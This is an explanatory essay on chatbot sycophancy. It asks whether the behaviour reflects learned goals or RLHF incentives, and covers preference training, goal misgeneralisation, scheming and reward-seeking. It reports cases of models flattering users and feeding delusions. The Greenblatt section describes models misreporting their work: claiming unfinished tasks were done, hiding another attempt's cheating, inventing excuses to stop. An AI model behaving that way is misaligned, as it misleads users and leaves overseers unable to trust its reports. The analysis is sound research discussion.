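# Sycophancy and Persuasive Misinformation in Chatbots: Misaligned Values or Training Incentives?

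## The behaviours in dispute and how chatbots are trained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time, which companies have trained further to answer people. They sometimes agree with users who are wrong or praise work that does not deserve it. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or in their interests. Occasionally, chatbots also become abusive or insist on a falsehood to someone who knows better. Some researchers see such behaviour as a sign that the systems have learned goals their makers did not intend, while others attribute it to the text the systems learn from and to training that rewards approval.

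Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe a mild case of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When they showed an assistant John Donne's poem "Song" and credited it to Sylvia Plath, the assistant discussed it as Plath's, though it named Donne when asked who wrote it. Hostility is rarer, but Google's Gemini once insulted a user and wished him dead, an incident Kopylova mentions in *Why We Humiliate Chatbots*, an article for the Russian site Lifehacker. Chatbots have also insisted on false claims. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat maintained that the year was still 2022 despite a user's objections.

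### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers first train a model to predict text. They feed it a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever came next. This training reinforces a false sentence as much as a true one if both appear equally often. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not converse. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gives only Bush's name and dates of office.

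*Supervised fine-tuning* produces most of that difference in format. The learning method stays the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with suitable answers, which the model is trained to imitate. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 such examples in 2022. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models. If the example answers are deferential, the model learns to imitate that too.

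Imitation gives the model no information about which of two passable answers is better. *Preference training* does. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

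where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of adjustable strength β holds the chatbot near its starting point. Lambert derives what this process would produce if it ran to its optimum: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

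That formula shows how judges' slight preference for agreement could make a chatbot markedly sycophantic without anyone intending it. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, one correcting the user and one agreeing, and the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the agreeing answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the correction. Halving β, which makes training push harder towards the score, raises the ratio to 7.4. These ratios describe the optimum, and real training runs stop short of it.

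One variant of RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the compared pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper on training data, explains. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the term RLHF for training against a reward model that someone else had already published, with no new human labels, so the approval a chatbot learns to win can be several steps removed from any actual person.

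The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, decides the reward. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarises the whole sequence by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, agreeing with a user's wrong answer earns no reward. But no such program exists for judging whether a poem is good or whether a user was right to quit a job, so developers still use preference training for those questions. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made checkable rewards famous, finished its training on a mixture of the two. In some 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train separate specialist models (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) and then distil them into a single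 chatbot. This makes it harder to tell which stage shaped the finished chatbot's behaviour.

### What the word sycophancy covers

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and much later work builds on their categories of sycophancy. The simplest category is agreeing with a user's factual mistakes. When a user offered a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", the assistants' accuracy fell, by as much as 27% for Meta's Llama 2. Another example is repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

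*Capitulation* means dropping a correct answer once the user objects. GPT-4 correctly named China when asked which country grew the most rice in 2020, but apologised and switched to India when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged in this way. The assistants also adjusted their praise to suit the user. They commented more warmly on the same argument, poem or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more coldly if the user disliked it. All five models are long obsolete, so these results can't be taken as measurements of chatbots on sale today.

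Later research also covers validation of conduct, where a user describes something they did, often in a quarrel, and the chatbot takes their side. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, on which models endorsed behaviour that an online community had judged wrong. Chatbots can also validate a user's self-image. Lambert quotes an example from GPT-4o after an April 2025 update, which OpenAI soon withdrew. The model told a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

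A shift towards the user's view can be reasonable, because an objection is some evidence and the user may have knowledge of the subject that the model lacks. One group that Ye and colleagues review therefore counts as sycophancy only the part of a shift that exceeds what an ideally rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. This definition is difficult to apply because someone has to decide what the rational shift would have been.

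Ye and colleagues doubt that one term should cover all these behaviours. They read 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the chatbot was responding to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it did so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers studied open agreement with a checkable falsehood, while only one studied chatbots quietly lowering their standards to suit a user's supposed ability. Model rankings also vary with the behaviour measured. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation.

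They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from "highly non-sycophantic" to "highly sycophantic". About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although the average over all 106 was very stable at 0.96. Abandoning a correct answer under pressure was rated the most sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise scored well above neutral, and deferential language scored barely above it. Preference training was named as the main cause by 89% of the researchers, but this is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence.

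The critique implies that a finding about why models give up correct answers may not explain why they flatter. Anyone who attributes sycophancy to a learned goal or to the raters should therefore say which behaviour they mean.

### Error, indifference and deception

Sharma and colleagues used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked. This ruled out the possibility that an assistant attributed Donne's poem to Plath because it didn't know who wrote it, which would be an error that better information could fix.

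Two explanations remain for the assistant's answer. The assistant may repeat whatever name appears in the prompt, regardless of who the true author is. This is indifference to truth, and the assistant would have produced "Donne" had the user written "Donne". Or the assistant may register that the author is Donne and produce "Plath" *because* giving the user a false belief, or gaining the approval that comes with it, serves some end. Only the second case is deception in the ordinary sense. It requires much more of the system, which must represent the truth and, in some form, the user's belief, and then use the difference between them. A correct answer in a separate conversation shows that the information is available to the model, but not that it was active when the model wrote the wrong name.

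Researchers differ on whether "sycophancy" implies intent. Ye and colleagues point out that dictionaries define a sycophant as insincere and self-interested, and that early writing on AI safety kept the implication of strategy. Most recent experimenters have dropped it and use the word only for a pattern in outputs, since they can seldom observe intent. One 2026 taxonomy nevertheless classifies sycophancy as deception because it can leave users with false beliefs, a standard that even things incapable of intent can meet.

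### Misaligned with whose wishes?

Lambert calls sycophancy a prominent example of misalignment. How alarming that claim is depends on which of two senses is meant. *Behavioural misalignment* means that a system reliably does what its developers did not intend, whatever the inner cause, as a thermostat wired backwards does. *Value misalignment* means that the unintended behaviour comes from a learned goal that differs from the intended one. Almost nobody disputes that sycophantic chatbots are behaviourally misaligned. The dispute is over whether their values are misaligned too, so people on both sides can correctly call them "misaligned".

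The definition mentions developers, but a chatbot's behaviour can also be judged against what users want. Three-quarters of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues thought that users prefer sycophantic answers. If they are right, a flattering chatbot gives users what they want in the moment. It still fails the standard they would endorse on reflection, for example after a business plan it praised has collapsed. A California bill, SB 1119, applies a similar standard, defining excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Hostility is easier to classify, because a chatbot that tells a user to die meets none of these standards.

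Developers' own aims can conflict. OpenAI's published specification has stated since February 2025 that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them". But a company can publish that rule and still train on a score that rewards flattery, which produces a chatbot that flatters users despite the specification.

### A bad reward and a bad generalisation

Specialists call that situation a *misspecified reward*. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. The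 learning itself worked correctly. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for targets had changed which strategy was best, and the program found it.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later moved it, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in the feedback favoured the intended goal.

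Success rates can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way still got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline, because the coin often lay on its path. But when it missed the coin, the program jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

A chatbot could become sycophantic in two ways. Raters may reward agreement with false statements, in which case the reward itself is at fault. Or raters may reward only accurate answers, but in training conversations where the users are mostly right. Saying what is true and saying what the user believes then earn nearly the same reward, so the chatbot could learn either, and the difference appears only when a user is mistaken. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together. Better raters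 would fix the first, but fixing the second requires training conversations in which the user is wrong.

A failure of skill differs from both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the difference with a system that plans ahead. Better prediction helps if the system merely predicts the world badly, but if it is planning towards the wrong goal, better prediction makes it more effective at pursuing that goal. This is why people who suspect that chatbots have learned such a goal worry about it more as the models improve.

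### What would count as evidence of a goal

It is easy to attribute a goal on too little evidence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say in *Goal Misgeneralization* that behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, and they expressly do not require an inner representation or a desire. In one case, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples of arithmetic, each containing exactly two unknown quantities to ask the user about. Given "6 + 2", Gopher responded, "What's 6?" By their definition, it had the goal of querying the user at least once before answering, but most people would say it had picked up a pattern from the ten examples.

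Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either the system is an "agent" optimising some reward, or it is a "device" following a fixed rule. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the agent explanation, averaged over all the rewards and rules considered plausible beforehand. They carried out the calculation in a small grid world. A chatbot's possible rules cannot all be listed, so one has to look for rougher signs, and four seem useful.

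A goal should persist across settings. If a model's goal is to win approval, it should seek approval in medical questions as well as poetry, and with new users as well as familiar ones. This is the weakest sign of a goal, because a habit that training rewarded everywhere will also appear everywhere.

It should adapt its means. The CoinRun levels differed, so the program had to find a new route to the right-hand end each time, and a memorised sequence of jumps would have failed. An equivalent chatbot, when it cannot agree with a user's claim, would win the user round with praise or by leaving out the bad news. A model that only echoes words from the prompt would be unable to switch methods in this way.

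A general disposition to be agreeable should spread to situations unlike those in training, and in forms that training never rewarded. Suppose a model learned to please people in conversation and then, while working on its own, slanted a progress report to satisfy the reader. Echoing a user's opinion would not explain that, since the user has stated none, but a general disposition might. Details such as whether the user stated an opinion therefore matter in interpreting such experiments.

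Finally, the behaviour should return after correction, either in another form or once the corrective training stops. The toy case is mildly encouraging. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin far more often in the test. But they varied the levels during training, before the program had learned to go right, and that is easier than removing a goal from a finished system.

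## The case that these behaviours reveal learned goals

The best-known argument that chatbots have acquired goals of their own starts from conversations in which they encouraged users' delusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, made the argument in August 2025 in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "AI-induced psychosis" is an informal label for cases in which a person's delusions begin or worsen over long exchanges with a chatbot. ChatGPT told a mechanic who had been using it for translation and troubleshooting that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. It convinced a woman whose schizophrenia was under control that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. These are extreme forms of the validation that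 researchers class as sycophancy.

### The "knows better" argument

In outline, Yudkowsky and Soares reason as follows.

1. Chatbots can say that feeding a delusion is wrong, and can describe how to avoid doing it.
2. In long conversations with people who are losing touch with reality, they feed the delusion anyway.
3. Their developers did not want this and tried for months to stop it, yet it continued.
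4. Therefore something other than the goal the developers intended is steering the models.

Anyone can confirm that chatbots give the right answer in the abstract by asking one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on press reports for how chatbots behave in practice, including a *New York Times* investigation of the case of Allan Brooks. One chatbot had led Brooks into a delusional state, and he recovered partly by consulting a different chatbot, which quickly identified the claims as baseless. The reporters then tested the chatbot that had helped him and found that it could also slide into encouraging delusions.

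The evidence about developers' efforts comes mostly from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". Three days later, after complaints about flattery, OpenAI used the prompt to tell the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and it later announced changes to the model's training as well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples from July and August in which chatbots were still feeding delusions or fawning on users. But in their notes they also quote OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which show that these efforts had more than halved the rate of sycophantic replies on one test in about four months, from 14.5% of prompts designed to elicit them to fewer than 6%.

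To show why the remaining behaviour is worrying, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man called John. He agrees that it is bad to make someone's psychosis worse, and that telling a person on the brink of psychosis that they are a genius would do so. Yet he often says this to friends who are on the brink. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should give John great power, whatever his reasons and however helpful he is to everyone else. The example also answers the objection that some breakdowns would have coincided with heavy chatbot use anyway. By their count, ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users, and about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. But John's conduct would be bad even if all his friends had been about to break down.

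They concede that the models do not seem to pursue psychosis strategically. When ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it made no attempt to have him pay vulnerable people to chat with it. Such an attempt would have been the best kind of evidence for a goal, because it would have shown the model finding new means to the same end. They also expect companies to reduce the problem with patches, and would not be surprised to see it "mostly solved eventually". But they predict that other problems will then keep appearing, because patches suppress the symptom without removing its source.

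### Does knowing better show a goal?

Inferring a goal from these facts requires assuming that a system able to state a principle will act on it unless a competing goal interferes. That isn't true even of people. A driving instructor can explain why drivers should check their mirrors and then forget to check hers on the way home, even though forgetting serves none of her goals.

A chatbot's tendency to act on the principle may likewise be real but too weak to last through hours of conversation in which each reply goes a little further than the last. Or the model may have two skills that training never connected. Answering a question about psychosis is like writing a medical reference work, while continuing a mystical dialogue is like writing fiction, and a model could be good at both without either affecting the other. The same doubt applies to the assistant that credited Donne's poem to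 Plath.

The Brooks case slightly favours these alternatives. A chatbot with a settled goal of affirming users would have had reason to affirm Brooks when he brought it a theory he had come to believe. But its verdict seems to have depended on whether the theory was new to it or it had already built on the theory over a long conversation. This makes a general drive to affirm people less likely, though it does not exclude a goal that becomes active only in certain contexts.

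Yudkowsky and Soares come close to granting this on a companion page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They say that six hours into a conversation, ChatGPT may in some sense forget what it knows about psychosis or have trouble accessing it. Or it may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, an upbeat cadence in users' replies, or, more likely in their view, a mixture too peculiar for anyone to guess. They add that "we can only speculate". This is a much weaker claim than the fourth step of the argument, since a model's behaviour can be explained without a rival goal if it has lost track of what it knows.

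The John example supports the conclusion that a system whose conduct departs from its stated principles should not be trusted with much power. Because the argument holds "regardless of the exact reason John behaves this way", it cannot show what that reason is. The conclusion requires only behavioural misalignment, which could come from a weak habit or two disconnected skills as well as from a learned goal.

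Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a similar difficulty about alarming AI behaviour in general. Researchers usually find such behaviour by looking for it, so it is unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use. It also often has a harmless explanation. For example, a model that deletes important files may have received conflicting instructions or misunderstood the situation. The institute therefore systematically varies features of the model's environment and measures which change its behaviour. Nobody has done this for the delusion cases in the supplement, which are anecdotes from uncontrolled conversations.

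### What would count against the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares treat months of unsuccessful repairs as evidence of an unintended drive, and they say in advance that a successful repair would leave the drive in place. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, object that a theory which accommodates every outcome predicts nothing. They compare accepting such a theory to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They also point out that OpenAI's models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed faults and corrected them. A forum essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, appeals to the same trend. It says developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, and it describes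 the resulting models as "really nice and somewhat naive".

The charge is fair against one part of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a patch may drive the weirdness "back into the closet", to emerge only in a superintelligence, and no observation of present chatbots could contradict that. But their whack-a-mole forecast, which implies that suppressing one form of the behaviour will be followed by another, would be wrong if several generations of chatbots passed without a new form appearing.

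Other findings would count against a learned goal behind the flattery. One would be that training a model not to overpraise poems also stopped it from taking users' sides in quarrels, and that no subtler kind of flattery replaced either behaviour. Another would be that the flattery vanished whenever the same user presented the same belief in a fresh conversation, since the length and tone of the earlier conversation would then explain it without a learned goal.

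The companion page lists six cases as support for "alien drives", including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks, an antisemitic episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT's sycophantic update. Barnett and colleagues also object that these are all recognisably human failings, so the list is better evidence for human-like drives. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point forum response, counters with behaviour that is harder to find in people, such as GPT-4o's fixation on spirals in some conversations. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, given what people have done to one another.

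For sycophancy, whether a learned goal is human or alien matters less than either side suggests. Wanting approval is a human motive, but a chatbot that had learned to want it would still have a goal its makers did not intend. Barnett and colleagues do undermine the argument that such a goal would lead to catastrophe, because that argument requires the goal to be alien as well as unintended.

The chatbot may also have been playing a character, with its misconduct as part of the role. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the drives that matter are those of the machinery that chooses the role. This leaves open whether that machinery has goals, since a mechanism could match a character to the conversation so far without preferring any outcome.

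### A weaker claim: seeking to appear successful

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defends a more modest position in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). When Greenblatt used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, largely autonomous projects, the models oversold their work, played down problems and often stopped early while reporting that they had finished. Telling a user that a job is done when it isn't also fits the definition of sycophancy, though here the falsehood flatters the model's own work.

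In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It presented this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When asked whether it had converted the program, it said it had not. On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. A third model, told to merge several attempts at a problem and describe how they differed, did not mention that one attempt owed its good score to blatant cheating. When Greenblatt asked about cheating, it identified the problem at once.

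These admissions are better evidence than a chatbot's general views on psychosis. Each model made its admission with the relevant work in front of it, soon after leaving the problem out, so it is harder to attribute the gap to two skills used in unrelated settings. Greenblatt is still cautious about what the models knew. A model may have been aware of the failure while it wrote its report, or it may have noticed the failure only when a question pointed to it. Determining which happened requires evidence about what the model represents internally.

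The excuses also changed as Greenblatt closed off earlier ones. He told Opus 4.5 to resist its tendency to stop early, then made it work through a checklist, then had a separate copy review the result. The model invented time limits, labelled unfinished parts as future work, and treated any budget he mentioned as grounds for stopping. Finally he let it exit only after declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes did so falsely. A fixed habit of stopping after a certain amount of work would not produce such variety. This behaviour is closer to a model changing its methods to reach a goal than anything in the psychosis cases, although a stock of separately learned excuses could look much the same from outside.

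Greenblatt uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for a model's tendency to act so that it looks as though it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, across many kinds of task. He attributes much of the behaviour, perhaps most, to a "kludge of motivations", an untidy collection of tendencies that each did well in training. He denies that it amounts to "coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage", and suspects "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning. He would regard a human colleague who behaved this way as pathologically dishonest, but he cautions that traits which go together in people need not go together in AIs, a point the story of John omits.

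He thinks the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning. When graders cannot easily check the work, a model that skips the hard parts and writes a confident summary may score better than one that attempts everything and reports its failures. This is consistent with his seeing the problem mostly on large tasks that no program could grade. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task, though he doesn't know how well that figure applies to other tasks. His evidence comes from one expert user who pushed two models to their limits, and he acknowledges that ordinary use would probably show less misconduct and that some examples may be failures of skill.

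Greenblatt also separates his cases from the supplement's. He guesses that much of what people call AI psychosis, especially with older models such as GPT-4o, came from the model going along with the user's mood as if in a role-play, and that this is mostly unrelated to apparent-success-seeking. He therefore does not treat the delusion cases as his main evidence, though he considers current models seriously misaligned.

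Looking a year ahead to April 2027, he thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would greatly diminish, or at least drop out of the top few obstacles to the models' usefulness, and about 45% likely that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as demanding for the models of that date as his were for Opus. He expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing one.

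Greenblatt's forecasts follow from his diagnosis, so they could refute it if they fail, whereas the "closet" version of the supplement's theory avoids this kind of test. If poor grading taught models to look successful, better grading should remove the behaviour where work is easy to check and leave it where work is hard to check. If the behaviour persisted on reliably graded tasks, that would suggest something other than the grading sustains it. Greenblatt does allow for some persistence, since he isn't sure how much would remain even if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

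### Why a cause in training does not rule out a goal

Greenblatt blames training incentives but still speaks of motivations, which can look inconsistent. *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* (2025), an essay about many of the same incidents, treats the flattery as "a structural problem with RLHF". People like praise and dislike criticism, so a model that learns from their reactions learns to praise. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* suggests that encouraging delusions is, in an important sense, a success of the training. A sceptic may say that if the tastes of the people giving feedback account for the behaviour, adding a goal explains nothing more.

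But where a goal came from and whether it exists are separate questions. A woman may love tennis because her parents praised her for playing it, and the praise doesn't make her love of tennis any less real. The CoinRun program pursued the right-hand end because of where the coin was in training, and that pursuit was real too. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe a related experiment in which training gave a program a real attachment to keys. The program trained where chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it still collected all the keys, even though it needed only half of them.

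Another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement adds that many different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and nobody can tell which as long as it is painting the barn. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce without making most of them want as many children as possible. In their informal online poll, about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined to pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes carried by each of a million children, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 offspring.

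Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution acts only on the genome, which holds little information compared with what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They consider gradient descent closer to the way a person learns. Someone raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too, so "you do get what you train for". This is a good reason to expect training to shape motives more predictably than evolution did. But it gives little reassurance about sycophancy, because training that rewards flattery would then predictably produce a model motivated to flatter.

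None of this establishes that sycophantic chatbots have a learned goal. Training can also produce a fixed habit, and the rewards that would create a desire to please would equally reinforce a habit of agreeing.

### Several motives, one behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to reason about which motives training is likely to produce. The model, developed at Redwood Research, treats an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions in some or all contexts. When a pattern leads to an action that earns high reward, reinforcement learning makes the pattern more influential. The patterns with the most influence after training should therefore be those that led to actions that increased their own influence. This effect has to be weighed against other factors that make some patterns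 likelier from the start, such as what the AI learned from its training text.

In this scheme, a *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions it "believes" will bring about some outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris keep the definition deliberately minimal, so that even a tendency to close an open bracket counts, and they don't claim that anything inside the AI resembles a desire. By that standard a sycophantic chatbot trivially has a motivation to please, much as Gopher had a "goal" of asking questions, so using the word doesn't settle the dispute. The model's account of how different motivations diverge is more useful.

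The behavioral selection model identifies three kinds of AI that could all earn top scores in training. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to their own continued influence. *Schemers* want some long-term outcome and behave well in training so that developers will release them with the power to pursue it. *Kludges* combine many narrower motives that happened to coincide with reward. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen gives "saying sycophantic things to the user" as an example of a motive a kludge might contain.

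If human raters had rewarded flattery, a reward-seeking model, a schemer and a kludge that included a taste for pleasing remarks would all have flattered them, but for different reasons. The reward-seeker should turn blunt if it learned that whoever was scoring it preferred bluntness. The schemer should flatter only while that helped it gain influence. The kludge would keep making pleasing remarks whoever was scoring, at least in conversations like those it trained on. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a comparable trial, the "honest test", in which developers credibly promise an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts, even though the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A model that wants to stay in use declines, to avoid being found out.

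A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a kludge of context-specific ones, and it can guide a model through unfamiliar tasks for which the kludge may have no suitable tendency. But context-specific habits need less reasoning, and if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough to score well on all of them. Mallen and Shlegeris also observe that current language models still behave much as their pretraining would suggest and often finish training without discovering every way to earn reward. A kludge is therefore the more natural guess for present chatbots, which matches Greenblatt's impression. However, Mallen and Shlegeris's model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and Mallen thinks such reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives.

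### Does the model come to want approval?

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that changes a network, and that nothing guarantees the network will come to value the signal. If so, a chatbot trained on approval does not necessarily want approval. When an AI is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent. Turner reserves the term *reward optimiser* for a system that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task.

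Turner argued that training which selects for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. He was responding to the common reply that such training must produce a system that seeks reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. For a chatbot, high scores may have accompanied agreement, warmth, confident phrasing or a contented user. Training could have strengthened a tendency towards any of these without making the chatbot seek high scores.

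Turner has since withdrawn part of the case. In the 2022 essay, Turner assumed that an agent early in training would have no concept of reward, and so no reward-directed thoughts to reinforce. In a later follow-up, Turner acknowledges that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training. The prediction fails if researchers publish a system that, without having been told or specially trained to do so, picks reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Others think Turner was wrong from the beginning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that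 reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

If Turner is right, it is less plausible that chatbots want a high approval score, but they could still have other goals. Turner expects trained agents to acquire values, as people come to care about their dogs rather than about the reward signals in their brains. On this account, a chatbot could learn to care about keeping users happy, and pursue that even where honesty would have scored better.

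The model's written reasoning does not settle the matter either. According to Turner, a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" may reveal a desire for reward, but the model may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues similarly that when rival motives produce the same outputs on the usual prompts, more prompts of the same kind will not distinguish them. It proposes examining the model's internals and intervening in ways that separate the motives.

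Researchers also disagree about how much the answer matters. Mallen expects a capable reward-seeker to find creative new ways to get what it wants, some of them harmful to humans, but thinks a kludge tuned to its training conditions is unlikely to pursue "highly unprecedented strategies". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that odd motives are tolerable as long as the AI still follows instructions safely, and that developers need not build systems with long-term aims at all. Greenblatt is more worried, although he too thinks current models are mostly kludges. He fears that training on longer and longer tasks could broaden a model's pursuit of apparent success until it tampers, over months, with how people judge its work.

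## The case that training on human approval produces them

A rival explanation attributes sycophancy to training, without making any claim about what a chatbot wants. People like answers that agree with them, and developers train chatbots on people's judgments of answers, so the chatbots learn to agree. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this possibility in 2021. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues provided the main empirical support for it by looking for a preference for agreement in the data that companies train on.

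Sharma and colleagues had tested five assistants from three companies and found the same kinds of sycophancy in all five, so a quirk of one company's methods was an unlikely cause. All three companies had used human feedback, which gave the researchers a reason to examine it. But all three had also trained their assistants on huge amounts of existing text, and the researchers tested no assistant made without human feedback, so the shared pattern was not enough to identify the cause.

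### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make its assistants helpful. In each pair, a person had chosen the answer they preferred. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, and then fitted a statistical model to predict the person's choice from these comparisons. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to have covered most of what was predictable.

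When two answers were otherwise alike, raters tended to choose the one that matched the user's views. No single feature had a large effect. The biggest shifts were about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56% of choices. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so an answer that endorsed a user's false belief gained from agreeing but lost from being untrue. These are correlations, and a language model labeled the answers' features, so part of the effect could come from an unlisted quality that usually accompanies agreement.

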